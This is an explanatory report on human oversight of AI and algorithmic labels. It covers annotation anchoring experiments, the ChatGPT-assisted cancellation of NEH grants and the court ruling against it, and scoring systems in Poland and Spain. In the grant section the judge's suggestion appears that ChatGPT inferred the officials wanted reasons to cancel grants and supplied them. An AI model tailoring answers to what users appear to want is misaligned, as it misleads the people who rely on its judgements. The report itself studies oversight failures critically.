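Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 labels against two sets of reference labels. The average F1 score was 0.47 when the reference labels were the majority labels of unaided workers, and 0.79 when they were the majority labels of workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. The score rose because the second set of reference labels was closer to GPT-4's labels. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the reference labels came from workers who had seen Llama's suggestions.

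The label "Basing decisions on data" shows how this happens. It is for speakers who mention considering data, research or evidence when deciding about vaccination. Unaided workers applied it to 4 quotes, and workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. GPT-4's F1 score on this label was 0.36 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.81 against the assisted workers' labels. The F1 score equals twice the number of shared cases divided by the total number of cases in the two sets. Both scores fit if GPT-4 applied the label to 18 quotes, including all 4 that unaided workers found (2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 18) = 0.36) and 15 of the 19 that assisted workers found (2 × 15 ÷ (19 + 18) = 0.81). An appendix table lists 12 quotes for GPT-4, but 12 is too few to produce a score of 0.81 against 19.

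The same change affects how common different motives seem in the conversations. The codebook lists three personal motives for health decisions. In the labels made without suggestions, data was the rarest, with 4 quotes, compared with 16 for getting back to normal and 21 for not wanting to catch the virus. In the labels made with suggestions, data tied for second. A health department deciding whether to publish more evidence or stress the return to normal life could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same 200 quotes, depending on which labels it used.

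The size of the effect varied between labels. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 on "Health Education & Support" but only from 0.45 to 0.55 on "Unmet community needs", so workers did not approve every suggested label. Its score on discussion of a post-pandemic future was 0.81 with either reference, presumably because that topic is easy to recognise.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that testing a model against labels it influenced is not standard practice. They are concerned that researchers may do so unknowingly when people approve a model's labels and the approved set later serves as reference labels. A team could then report a score of 0.79, conclude that the model is reliable, and apply it to thousands more texts. To avoid this, the team needs a separate set of labels that people assigned without seeing the model's suggestions, for instance on a random sample of the texts.

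### Did the suggestions teach the task?

A more favourable reading of the results is that the suggestions helped workers apply the codebook properly. The workers were not specialists, and they had to consider 20 labels for each quote after as little as three minutes on the instructions. In a preliminary test, unaided workers showed only low to medium agreement, depending on the label. Some workers must have overlooked labels that they would have accepted if someone had pointed them out. Annotators made this kind of mistake in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels the attributes of speakers in several languages. They missed that "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" (Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!") suggests a vegetarian speaker, and a language model caught it.

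Workers with suggestions also failed attention checks no more often than those without, and the overall failure rate was 11.6 per cent. But Schroeder and colleagues had chosen check questions on which nearly everyone had already agreed (13 or 14 people out of 15 for the New York quotes). Passing them shows that a worker read the quotes and understood the basic task, but it is weak evidence that the worker would reject a doubtful suggestion on a borderline quote.

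There is some evidence that reviewers are worst at catching errors that require an understanding of the classification rules, and doubts about a contested label nearly always concern those rules. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors themselves. Workers caught 82 per cent of mistyped figures and about 77 per cent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that they could recognise only by knowing what counts as a valid figure.

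Workers with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptical workers, who rejected more correct figures. When rejecting a figure took more work because workers had to type in the right value, they rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect.

None of this shows that the unaided labels were correct. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained people and five models independently label 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform, using labels from a codebook of 72. On average, a person and a model shared only 30 per cent of the labels that either gave a message, while two people shared 52 per cent. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so low agreement with people is not limited to the older models that Schroeder's team used. Yet an education researcher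 who compared the labels without knowing their source preferred the person's in 51.5 per cent of clear choices and the model's in 48.5 per cent.

Despite this near-tie, the results differed widely between labels. When only a model or only a person had applied "Inquiry and Deep Questions", the researcher endorsed the label 65 per cent of the time if it came from a model and 23 per cent if it came from a person. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils' levels, the figures were 27 per cent for models and 86 per cent for people. These rates rest on few cases and one person's judgement. But if they are roughly right, reviewers who followed a model on both labels would apply the first more accurately and the second less accurately. The suggestions would help overall only if reviewers could tell which to reject.

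Schroeder's experiment did not test whether workers kept applying the codebook in the same way after the suggestions stopped, as they should have if they had learned the task from them. *AnnotateThis*, a system for training research assistants, offers a little evidence. The research assistants refined a model's instructions for identifying pessimism about climate action in social media posts. Their own labels moved slightly away from those of experts when they worked without expert guidance (a change in F1 of −0.034) and slightly closer when they had it (+0.019). These changes are small, and they provide no evidence that working with a model is enough to teach people to interpret a concept as an expert does.

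### Rival suggestions and trained annotators

A better test is to give separate groups of reviewers suggestions from different models. If reviewers learn the codebook from the suggestions, each model should score about as well against the other group's labels as against its own group's. Schroeder and colleagues gave one group GPT-4's suggestions and another Llama's, but reported each model's score only against its own group's labels. They released the annotations, so other researchers could score each model against the other group's labels.

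Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, had already run this test on grammar. Their annotators were five MIT students with two months of training and several more months of practice. For each of 360 sentences, one student marked the grammatical structure from scratch and another checked the result. Two others corrected the output of two programs, Turbo and RBG, without knowing where it came from. The table gives the percentage of words on which each program matched the resulting labels.

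| Reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people from scratch | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Made by correcting Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| Made by correcting RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two programs scored equally well against labels that people made from scratch, but each scored higher than the other against labels made by correcting its own output. A researcher who compared them on corrected labels would have favoured whichever program the annotators had corrected. Each program also scored two to three points higher on labels made by correcting the other's output than on labels made from scratch. Teaching or mistakes common to both programs could explain this smaller gain, but neither explains the larger gain that each program made on labels corrected from its own output.

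The fifth student then ranked the competing labels without knowing their source. When an annotator had approved a label that only one program had produced, the student preferred the label made from scratch in 74 to 85 per cent of cases, compared with 52 to 58 per cent when both programs had produced it. Trained annotators had therefore approved many labels that an equally trained colleague considered worse than those made from scratch. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* likewise moved towards the AI's estimate whether it was better or worse than their own. Anchoring, the pull of a suggestion on a later judgement, evidently affects trained people as well as inexperienced crowd workers, although nobody has repeated Schroeder's experiment with specialists in the communities concerned.

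Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing reviewers alternatives instead of a single set of labels. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three psychology experts reviewed 101 texts that GPT-4 and a person had labelled differently. They saw the two labels side by side, in random order, without being told which came from GPT-4. Each expert chose the two about equally often. Showing two suggestions seems an improvement because reviewers have no default to approve. But the experts did not first label the texts unaided, so it is unclear whether they would have thought of either label themselves.

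### The loss of disagreement

Annotators who have all seen the same suggested label may agree because of the suggestion. Their agreement, which researchers usually treat as a sign that labels are reliable, is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between annotators who work independently. A majority vote won't correct the resulting errors, because it works by cancelling mistakes that different people make on different texts. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors in reviewed labels were more systematic than those of people working alone.

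When a category is contested, disagreement between workers is informative. If five people working without suggestions split three to two over whether a post is hate speech, the split shows that the post is near a disputed boundary, and a platform might send it for closer review. If a model's suggestion makes the vote unanimous, the post looks like a clear case. The two people who would have objected may have had good reasons, perhaps because they know the group the post describes, but the final labels don't show that anyone would have disagreed.

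*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) reports a milder result. Two annotators checked a model's labels for the emotions in 40 texts, and agreed with each other and with the model 70 to 80 per cent of the time. When they labelled without seeing the model's output, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50 per cent longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. This is weak evidence, because there were only two annotators and they had already worked with the model's labels before the unaided round, so they may have picked up some of its labelling patterns.

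The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* saw the model's output only after recording their own judgement. This answer-first design keeps the original disagreement available to examine. It gives up any time that suggestions would have saved, but on Schroeder's task they saved none, since the unaided workers were the fastest.

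## ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums, libraries and other organisations. Officials had sorted many of them by asking ChatGPT whether they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which President Trump had told agencies to stop funding. Some of the recipients and several scholarly associations sued, and on 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in their favour. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so it gives an unusually full account of what officials did with a model's labels and who had a chance to correct them.

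### How the officials sorted the grants

At the NEH, expert panels normally review grant applications, staff make recommendations, a council of private citizens advises, and the chair decides. Chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time. Cancellations were very rare. Adam Wolfson, a senior official with about two decades at the agency, could recall only "a couple", and the examples he remembered involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants.

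After the president's orders in early 2025, NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one "high", "medium", "low" or "N/A" for its links to DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology". The staff knew the agency's work and assigned these ratings unaided. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, testified that the aim was to identify grants for possible cancellation, but a rating did not by itself cancel a grant.

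On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the president had created to cut spending, met the NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties and had no experience of government, of managing grants or of judging work in the humanities. They received the staff's spreadsheet the next day. According to a list of court exhibits published by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, Fox marked all the grants that staff had flagged as involving DEI, regardless of how strong they had thought the link was.

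Fox then looked for DEI in grants that staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT short descriptions from the spreadsheet and asked about each one, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No." and give a brief explanation, all in fewer than 120 characters. The spreadsheet of results covers 1,162 descriptions.

Fox gave ChatGPT no codebook. The government admitted that he had not defined DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The words "at all" also made the criterion very broad, since a history of almost any place or people has some connection with culture or identity. ChatGPT often answered "Yes" to descriptions that mentioned such things only in general terms. The required format probably made this worse, because it had no option for doubtful cases and required the verdict before the explanation.

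Another cause, McMahon suggests, may be that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. This is possible but speculative. The question called for a factual answer and did not mention cancellation, and ChatGPT answered "No" for some descriptions. The low bar and the missing definition could explain the results on their own.

Neither official read the applications or consulted project websites or the NEH's own reviews. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the short description, the size of the grant and whether any money remained unspent. They therefore had little more information about each project than ChatGPT had, and could not have caught a mistake that only the full application would reveal.

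The second look was also one-sided, because Fox used ChatGPT to find DEI in grants that staff had cleared but not to clear grants that staff had flagged. A grant avoided the DEI label only if both staff and ChatGPT cleared it. Suppose staff wrongly flag 10 of 100 unrelated grants, and ChatGPT wrongly flags 30 per cent of the other 90, which is 27. The final list then contains 37 false alarms instead of 10. Where staff and ChatGPT disagreed, Fox let ChatGPT's "Yes" replace the staff's "N/A", although the sensible response would have been to read the application.

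The final lists included about 1,477 grants for cancellation and left only about 40 from the Biden years in place, mostly for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 were labelled as DEI. Fox sent most of the notices on 2 April, three weeks after the first meeting. Several recipients had already arranged leave from their jobs to do the work. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, lost the rest of a $60,000 fellowship partway through the year. According to the complaint, the fellowship's terms barred her from teaching that year.

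### What ChatGPT counted as DEI

One of the grants would have paid to digitise ageing tapes of Boston Pops concerts broadcast on the radio between 1958 and 1979. ChatGPT answered that preserving historical recordings promotes diversity, equity and inclusion "by sharing valuable cultural heritage". Another would have restored the oldest surviving house from the Dutch colonial period in Albany, New York. The stated reason was that the work celebrated the period's architecture and culture. A third project, *How the City Became Plastic*, was a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT only repeated that the industry had influenced officials and added "#DEI".

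These labels are wrong under any ordinary definition. The dictionary definitions McMahon cites concern the fair treatment and inclusion of people, particularly those who have faced exclusion, and none of the three explanations identifies any such people. A reviewer could have seen this from the explanations without reading the applications.

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", which implies someone checked them. But neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with a "Yes". McMahon found no evidence that either official had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's explanations made sense.

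Other labels were contested rather than plainly mistaken. One grant supported a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an episode of anti-Black violence during Reconstruction, after the American Civil War. ChatGPT labelled the grant DEI because the massacre had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed under oath, explaining that the film was "focused on a singular race", but McDonald disagreed. They agreed on what the film covered but defined DEI differently. Fox counted any focus on an ethnicity, culture or gender as DEI. McDonald, when asked about one of the grants, said he had no basis to conclude that the money would advance a social or political viewpoint he associated with DEI.

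A large part of American history counts as DEI under Fox's definition, but perhaps very little does under McDonald's. With a codebook, the officials would have had to choose between these definitions before sorting any grants, and McDonald would have had something specific to object to. Without one, nobody knew what definition ChatGPT applied to each description, or whether it stayed the same from one grant to the next.

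### The acting chairman's objections

McDonald was nominally the human in the loop. The law gave the NEH's chair power over grants, and Fox sent him the lists before the cancellations. But nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the explanations. They appeared alongside the staff's ratings in spreadsheets, in a column headed "DEI Rationale", so he could easily have taken them for the work of officials. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel.

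He objected anyway. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the rationale made clear that a project had no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding", but he conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation.

When lawyers later showed McDonald individual explanations from ChatGPT, he readily found faults. One grant was for a way to digitise flap books, old books with parts that readers can lift, so that the flaps would still work on screen. ChatGPT had called this "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said mischaracterised the grant. He also rejected the label on a project to digitise African-American newspapers from California. Unlike the reviewers in the labelling experiments, who often missed a model's errors, McDonald noticed at least some of ChatGPT's,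 but this did not prevent the cancellations.

McDonald also worked under pressure that the officials had partly invented. On 31 March Fox told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. DOGE staff drafted the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an address outside the NEH. On 3 April Fox reported that they had delivered 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organisations in one night.

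McDonald still maintained that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not accept this, partly because McDonald could not explain why the officials had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. For example, he did not know why they had kept a grant to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an online encyclopedia of Virginia. An outsider who saw only McDonald's signature on the notices would have concluded that a responsible person had approved every cancellation.

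### The ruling

McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. The first was that DOGE had no authority to make them. Congress gave the NEH chair the power to award grants, with the council's advice, and the law's rules for existing grants deal with recipients who fail to do what the money was for. The law gives DOGE no role. A presidential order can't create a power that Congress has withheld, and these orders only asked DOGE to advise the heads of agencies. The government argued that McDonald had made the decisions, but the emails and testimony contradicted this.

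The claim that DOGE lacked authority depended on knowing how the officials had worked. When McMahon temporarily suspended the cancellations in July 2025, the plaintiffs had not yet shown that they were likely to win on this claim. The government then produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or ChatGPT. After a court order, it produced about 3,700 more. With these documents and the officials' testimony, the plaintiffs won the claim.

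The second ground was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. NEH grants support the recipients' own speech, so officials may not withdraw them over a viewpoint they dislike, although the government may choose its own message and Congress may decline to fund an activity. McMahon held that the officials had penalised grants for expressing views associated with DEI, and had also penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration.

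On this analysis, it did not matter whether a grant really concerned DEI. Officials had acted because they believed it did, or because ChatGPT had classified it that way, and that was enough to make the cancellation unlawful. The plaintiffs therefore didn't have to prove any label wrong, and the court could rule on more than a thousand labels together. In disputes over other contested categories, too, challenging the use of a label avoids the need for a definition that the other side accepts, which proving the label mistaken would require.

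The government argued that an elected administration may set new priorities and reduce waste. McMahon agreed that it may do so for future grants, within the limits Congress has set. But the officials had cancelled grants that had already been awarded, using criteria that conflicted with the NEH's founding law. That law directs the agency to support work on American culture, including the culture of "a minority, inner city, rural, or tribal community".

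The third ground was equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the government. Officials who classify by race, ethnicity or religion must show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Two grants for veterans show why the labels failed this test. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognise their contributions and experiences. It answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss literature about war, because the programme "focuses on veterans". The programmes differed in other ways, but ChatGPT's explanations suggest that ethnicity was the deciding factor.

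Fox testified that he had done nothing to ensure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race. McMahon held that the cancellations would fail even the most lenient legal test, because a project's focus on Black or Jewish history is no evidence that it is wasteful or lacks merit.

### Whose labels they were

Government lawyers also argued that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, not the government's. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox had copied the explanations word for word into the spreadsheets he used to prepare the final list. McMahon concluded that once the government uses a model's classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the officials to lawyers who file briefs citing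 cases that an AI invented, and who can't escape punishment by blaming the software.

The officials also endorsed some of the labels in their testimony. Fox defended the label on a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used for slave labour, calling the film "inherently related to DEI". But the attribution rests on the officials' use of the labels rather than their agreement with them, so it should also apply when an official approves a list without reading it. Otherwise, an institution could reduce its responsibility by checking less, which would reward the behaviour that human review is supposed to prevent.

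An institution that tests its model, checks the results carefully and still makes an occasional mistake is responsible for its labels, but that does not mean it has broken the law. It could defend the labels by showing how it made them. The decision comes from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. It also concerns constitutional claims against the government, which would not normally apply to a private company that sorts posts or job applicants.

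### Appeals and payments

The case appears to be unfinished as of December 2026. An advocacy group's page on the case, the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, says the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection. In May 2026 the same court heard an argument on separate claims, apparently those about the wider dismantling of the NEH, including its staff cuts and closed programmes. McMahon had dismissed those claims in July 2025, and the plaintiffs appealed that August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

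Winning the case does not guarantee that the recipients will be paid. The July 2025 order stopped the NEH from giving the money to anyone else while the case continued, but McMahon did not order the agency to pay the recipients. By law, many claims for money under government contracts go to the Court of Federal Claims, so recipients may have to sue there for an order for payment. Setting aside the cancellations could still lead the agency to release the funds.

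Another case shows that this distinction can matter. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against the administration's mass freeze on grants under two Biden-era spending laws, but said that agencies can't be forced to pay the grants out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). It is unclear how much of the NEH money has reached its intended recipients.

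### Trust or pretext

The officials may simply have relied too much on ChatGPT. They did not know what definition of DEI ChatGPT was using, yet they adopted its answers wholesale and acted on explanations that a quick reading would have discredited. Cavanaugh considered the short descriptions "thorough". Fox still defended several of the labels a year later, although he was a witness in a lawsuit and had an obvious reason to defend what he did.

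The officials may instead have already decided to cancel most of the grants and used ChatGPT to supply reasons. On the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years, with about $322 million unspent that could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald understood that the aim was "a clean slate". Fox testified that he used ChatGPT "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, and that his second review was meant to find more grants to cancel. Wolfson, who watched from inside the NEH, said the officials made clear at various points that they wanted to remove any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

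The totals in the opinion suggest that ChatGPT's answers did not decide which grants survived, because officials also cancelled most of the grants without the DEI label. They cancelled about 1,477 grants, of which 1,057 had the label and about 420 did not. They spared about 40, and Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep. So officials cancelled about 91 per cent of the roughly 460 grants without the label, compared with 100 per cent of those with it.

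These figures are approximate, and they can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. The officials might have found it harder to cancel so many grants without reasons to offer. Still, the figures suggest that a perfectly accurate model would have saved few of the projects that ChatGPT mislabelled.

The pretext reading also has a difficulty, because the officials made little use of their supposed cover story. The standard notice to recipients cited the president's agenda and the need to redirect funds, and did not mention DEI. The government also left the ChatGPT material out of the documents it first gave the court. If the explanations were meant to persuade anyone, it was probably McDonald, who received them in the spreadsheets. DOGE did present the cancellations to the public as a move away from DEI, but only in a post on X in late May, after the lawsuits had begun.

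The evidence best fits the explanation that the officials wanted to cancel nearly every grant and so had little reason to care whether the labels were right. This still counts as overreliance, but automation bias explains it less well, because that bias applies to people who are trying to get the right answer. Such people can improve, as Shaw and Nave's participants did when they received payment and feedback. McDonald told Fox and Cavanaugh that some of their labels had no basis, and they went ahead anyway. A warning on ChatGPT's answers, or a display of its confidence, would probably have made no difference to them.

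### The officials' own keyword lists

Fox had started sorting the grants before he first met the NEH's leaders. He searched their descriptions for a list of words he called "Detection Codes", including "Tribal", "Immigrants", "Equality", "Citizenship", "Melting Pot" and "Gay". He then sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and admitted that these headings reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views. The "craziest" included a virtual-reality visit to Mesa Verde National Park with Native American guides, and a book about HIV/AIDS activism in prisons. The Constitutional Accountability Center points out that Fox did not run similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual".

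People chose these words and headings, and the results were no more careful than ChatGPT's. The searches also relied on short descriptions and did not replace the list with a definition. Having the same two officials do more of the work instead of ChatGPT would therefore not have protected the recipients.

One advantage of the keyword list was that anyone who read it could see why a grant matched and object to a particular word. ChatGPT wrote a separate sentence for each project, which made a mass search look more like individual assessment. A thousand tailored explanations take far longer to challenge than a few dozen keywords, even if nobody put any more thought into them.

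The NEH staff's ratings were also human judgements, made by people who were much better informed. But the staff made them to find grants that might be cancelled, and McMahon counted the ratings among the parts of the process that served an unconstitutional purpose. More accurate labels might have spared the Boston Pops tapes and the house in Albany, but it would still have been unlawful to cancel the documentary about the Colfax Massacre.

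## Officials who review scores given to people

The officials who cancelled the humanities grants wanted a particular outcome before they consulted ChatGPT. Most officials who review a computer's labels instead work through routine cases, in which a program gives each person a score or category and the rules let the official change it. Two European systems worked this way, one for unemployed people in Poland and one for victims of domestic violence in Spain. Both used scoring formulas rather than chatbots, but the officials had the same task as someone who reviews a language model's labels.

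### Sorting unemployed people in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". Profile I was for people with the best prospects, who could get a few services, including help finding a job. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in profile III, supposedly the least employable, could join only special programmes that job centres rarely ran.

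Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, describe the formula using documents that the labour ministry had tried to keep secret. The formula used the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age, gender and education, came from existing records, and a clerk chose the other 16 from fixed lists during an interview. The software gave each answer or combination of answers between 0 and 8 points, with more points for lower employability. It combined the points into two weighted totals, one for how far a person was from the labour market and one for how ready they were to work, and compared the result with fixed cut-offs.

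The formula relied on a debatable idea of what makes someone employable. One question asked what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. The possible answers included working without a contract, although Polish law requires a written one. The ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of a good attitude, so willingness to work illegally counted in a person's favour.

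The ministry chose the cut-offs to put about 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III, rather than basing them on an estimate of what each person needed. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15. It expected the change to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people, so someone could get a different label although nothing about them had changed. The actual shares were 2, 65 and 33 per cent, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. Under the law, help only had to be "appropriate" to a person's "needs", so a clerk who doubted a profile had no clear standard to check it against.

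### Why the clerks rarely changed a profile

The clerks had the final say on profiles but seldom changed them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report ministry figures showing that clerks changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, although 49.3 per cent of clerks had changed at least one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, citing later research, put the rate at "below 4 per cent".

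Clerks could accept a profile without explanation, but to change one they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all changes. Clerks also had little time. In 2014 each clerk had an average of 234 unemployed people, and that December the average interview took 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less, which leaves at most 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which adds up to seven to eight hours of interviews.

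In its training material, the ministry also directed the clerks' suspicion towards the claimants rather than the formula. It told clerks they could change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers.

The clerks had much more influence than the override rate suggests, because they chose the answers that the software scored. The list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One clerk recorded homelessness as "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and as a lack of job-seeking skills if the main problem was hygiene. Another strategy was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score. Clerks also had to simplify conditional answers, for example when someone would accept a long commute only for good pay. Claimants could not see the list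 of answers or what the clerk had ticked, so they could not correct the clerk's choices.

Suppose clerks openly change 6 of 1,000 profiles and choose the answers in another 100 cases to get the profile they want. They have determined the result in 106 cases, but the override rate is 0.6 per cent. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, conclude that such workarounds partly explain why clerks who were critical of the algorithm seldom overrode it. Clerks had to justify changes in writing, which was meant to make them accountable but probably encouraged some to use their discretion where they did not have to give reasons.

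The system ended for a different reason. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (June 2018), Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down the legal basis for collecting the data because such rules belonged in a statute, not a ministerial regulation. It let the provision stand for another 12 months, and a new government withdrew profiling in 2019. The Tribunal also held that the lack of a separate appeal against a profile was constitutional. Because there was no such appeal, the clerk had been most people's main chance of getting a profile corrected.

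### Scoring the risk of domestic violence in Spain

Spain's Interior Ministry has run VioGén since 2007. When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, police officers complete a questionnaire about the violence, the man and her circumstances, and the software estimates the risk of further violence. The Ministerio de Igualdad's *Atención policial* lists five risk levels, from "no apreciado" (no risk detected) through low, medium and high to extreme, each with its own police measures. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that these measures range from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button for the victim. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has worked on VioGén since its early years, declined to disclose the formula to AlgorithmWatch but said it gives more weight to factors that research links to repeated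 violence.

An official guide, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), describes the VioGen risk assessment as an aid to the professional's decision. Officers can raise the score if they see a greater risk, and some have lowered it, but they rarely do either. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, cites officials who said that police accept the score about 95 per cent of the time. Eticas' *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022), an outside audit, attributes this figure to a 2014 doctoral thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona. Officials gave the same figure ten years later, but it is unclear whether anyone had measured it again.

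López Ossorio regards this acceptance as partly a success. He told Australia's ABC News that officers with long experience of the tool tend to trust it, and that it reduces bias in their judgements. This argument is reasonable if the scores are better than the officers' unaided assessments, but we can't tell from an override rate of 5 per cent whether they are.

The outcomes don't settle the matter either. According to the Interior Ministry, about 8 per cent of the women with a negligible risk score and 14 per cent of those with a low one reported further harm. But a low score means that violence is unlikely, not impossible, so these cases do not prove that the scores were wrong or that an officer should have noticed. Scores that are too high are even harder to detect. Suppose police give extra protection to 100 women with high scores and 10 of them suffer further violence. Perhaps 40 would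 have suffered it without the protection, but someone who sees only the result might conclude that 90 of the scores were too high.

Partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women after VioGén assessed them. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 such killings and found that 55 of the women had negligible or low scores. This is alarming, but what it shows about the scores depends on how common low scores are. If 90 per cent of all cases had negligible or low scores, and the other 43 victims had higher ones, the rate of killings would still be about seven times as high among cases with higher scores. The score would then be informative about risk in general, but a low score would still be a poor reason to stop looking closely at a woman's case.

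VioGén is still expanding. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), the ministry's security department, issued a new protocol in January 2025. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model removes the "no apreciado" level. Valencia's local police signed up to the system in March 2026, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y el Ayuntamiento* (2026).

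### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Officials may also accept some recommendations more readily than others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), which reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people made a hypothetical decision about school staff with the help of a prediction. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias.

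The result suggests that people did not give advice extra weight for coming from a machine, but it does not show that they examined the advice properly. Someone who follows any advice without checking it would treat the algorithm and the expert alike, and so would show no automation bias by this measure.

The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied whether the advice matched an ethnic stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it was about a member of a minority, a pattern that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence". The pattern was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert as when it came from an algorithm. If officials behave this way, an algorithm that is equally accurate for every group could still lead to unequal decisions, because officials would correct its mistakes about some groups more often than others.

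The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It is the only direct test on officials, so the evidence for selective adherence comes from the public. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk scores. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants also differ from the general public in training and experience, and they may have been careful to avoid looking prejudiced in a survey.

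*"Just like I thought"* (2023), by Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, tested confirmation more generally by giving Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust. The experiment did not involve stereotypes, so it is not a replication, but it suggests that officials use a system's output partly to confirm what they already think. If so, a high acceptance rate could simply mean that the system and the officials usually agree.

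### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether professionals correct a discriminatory AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

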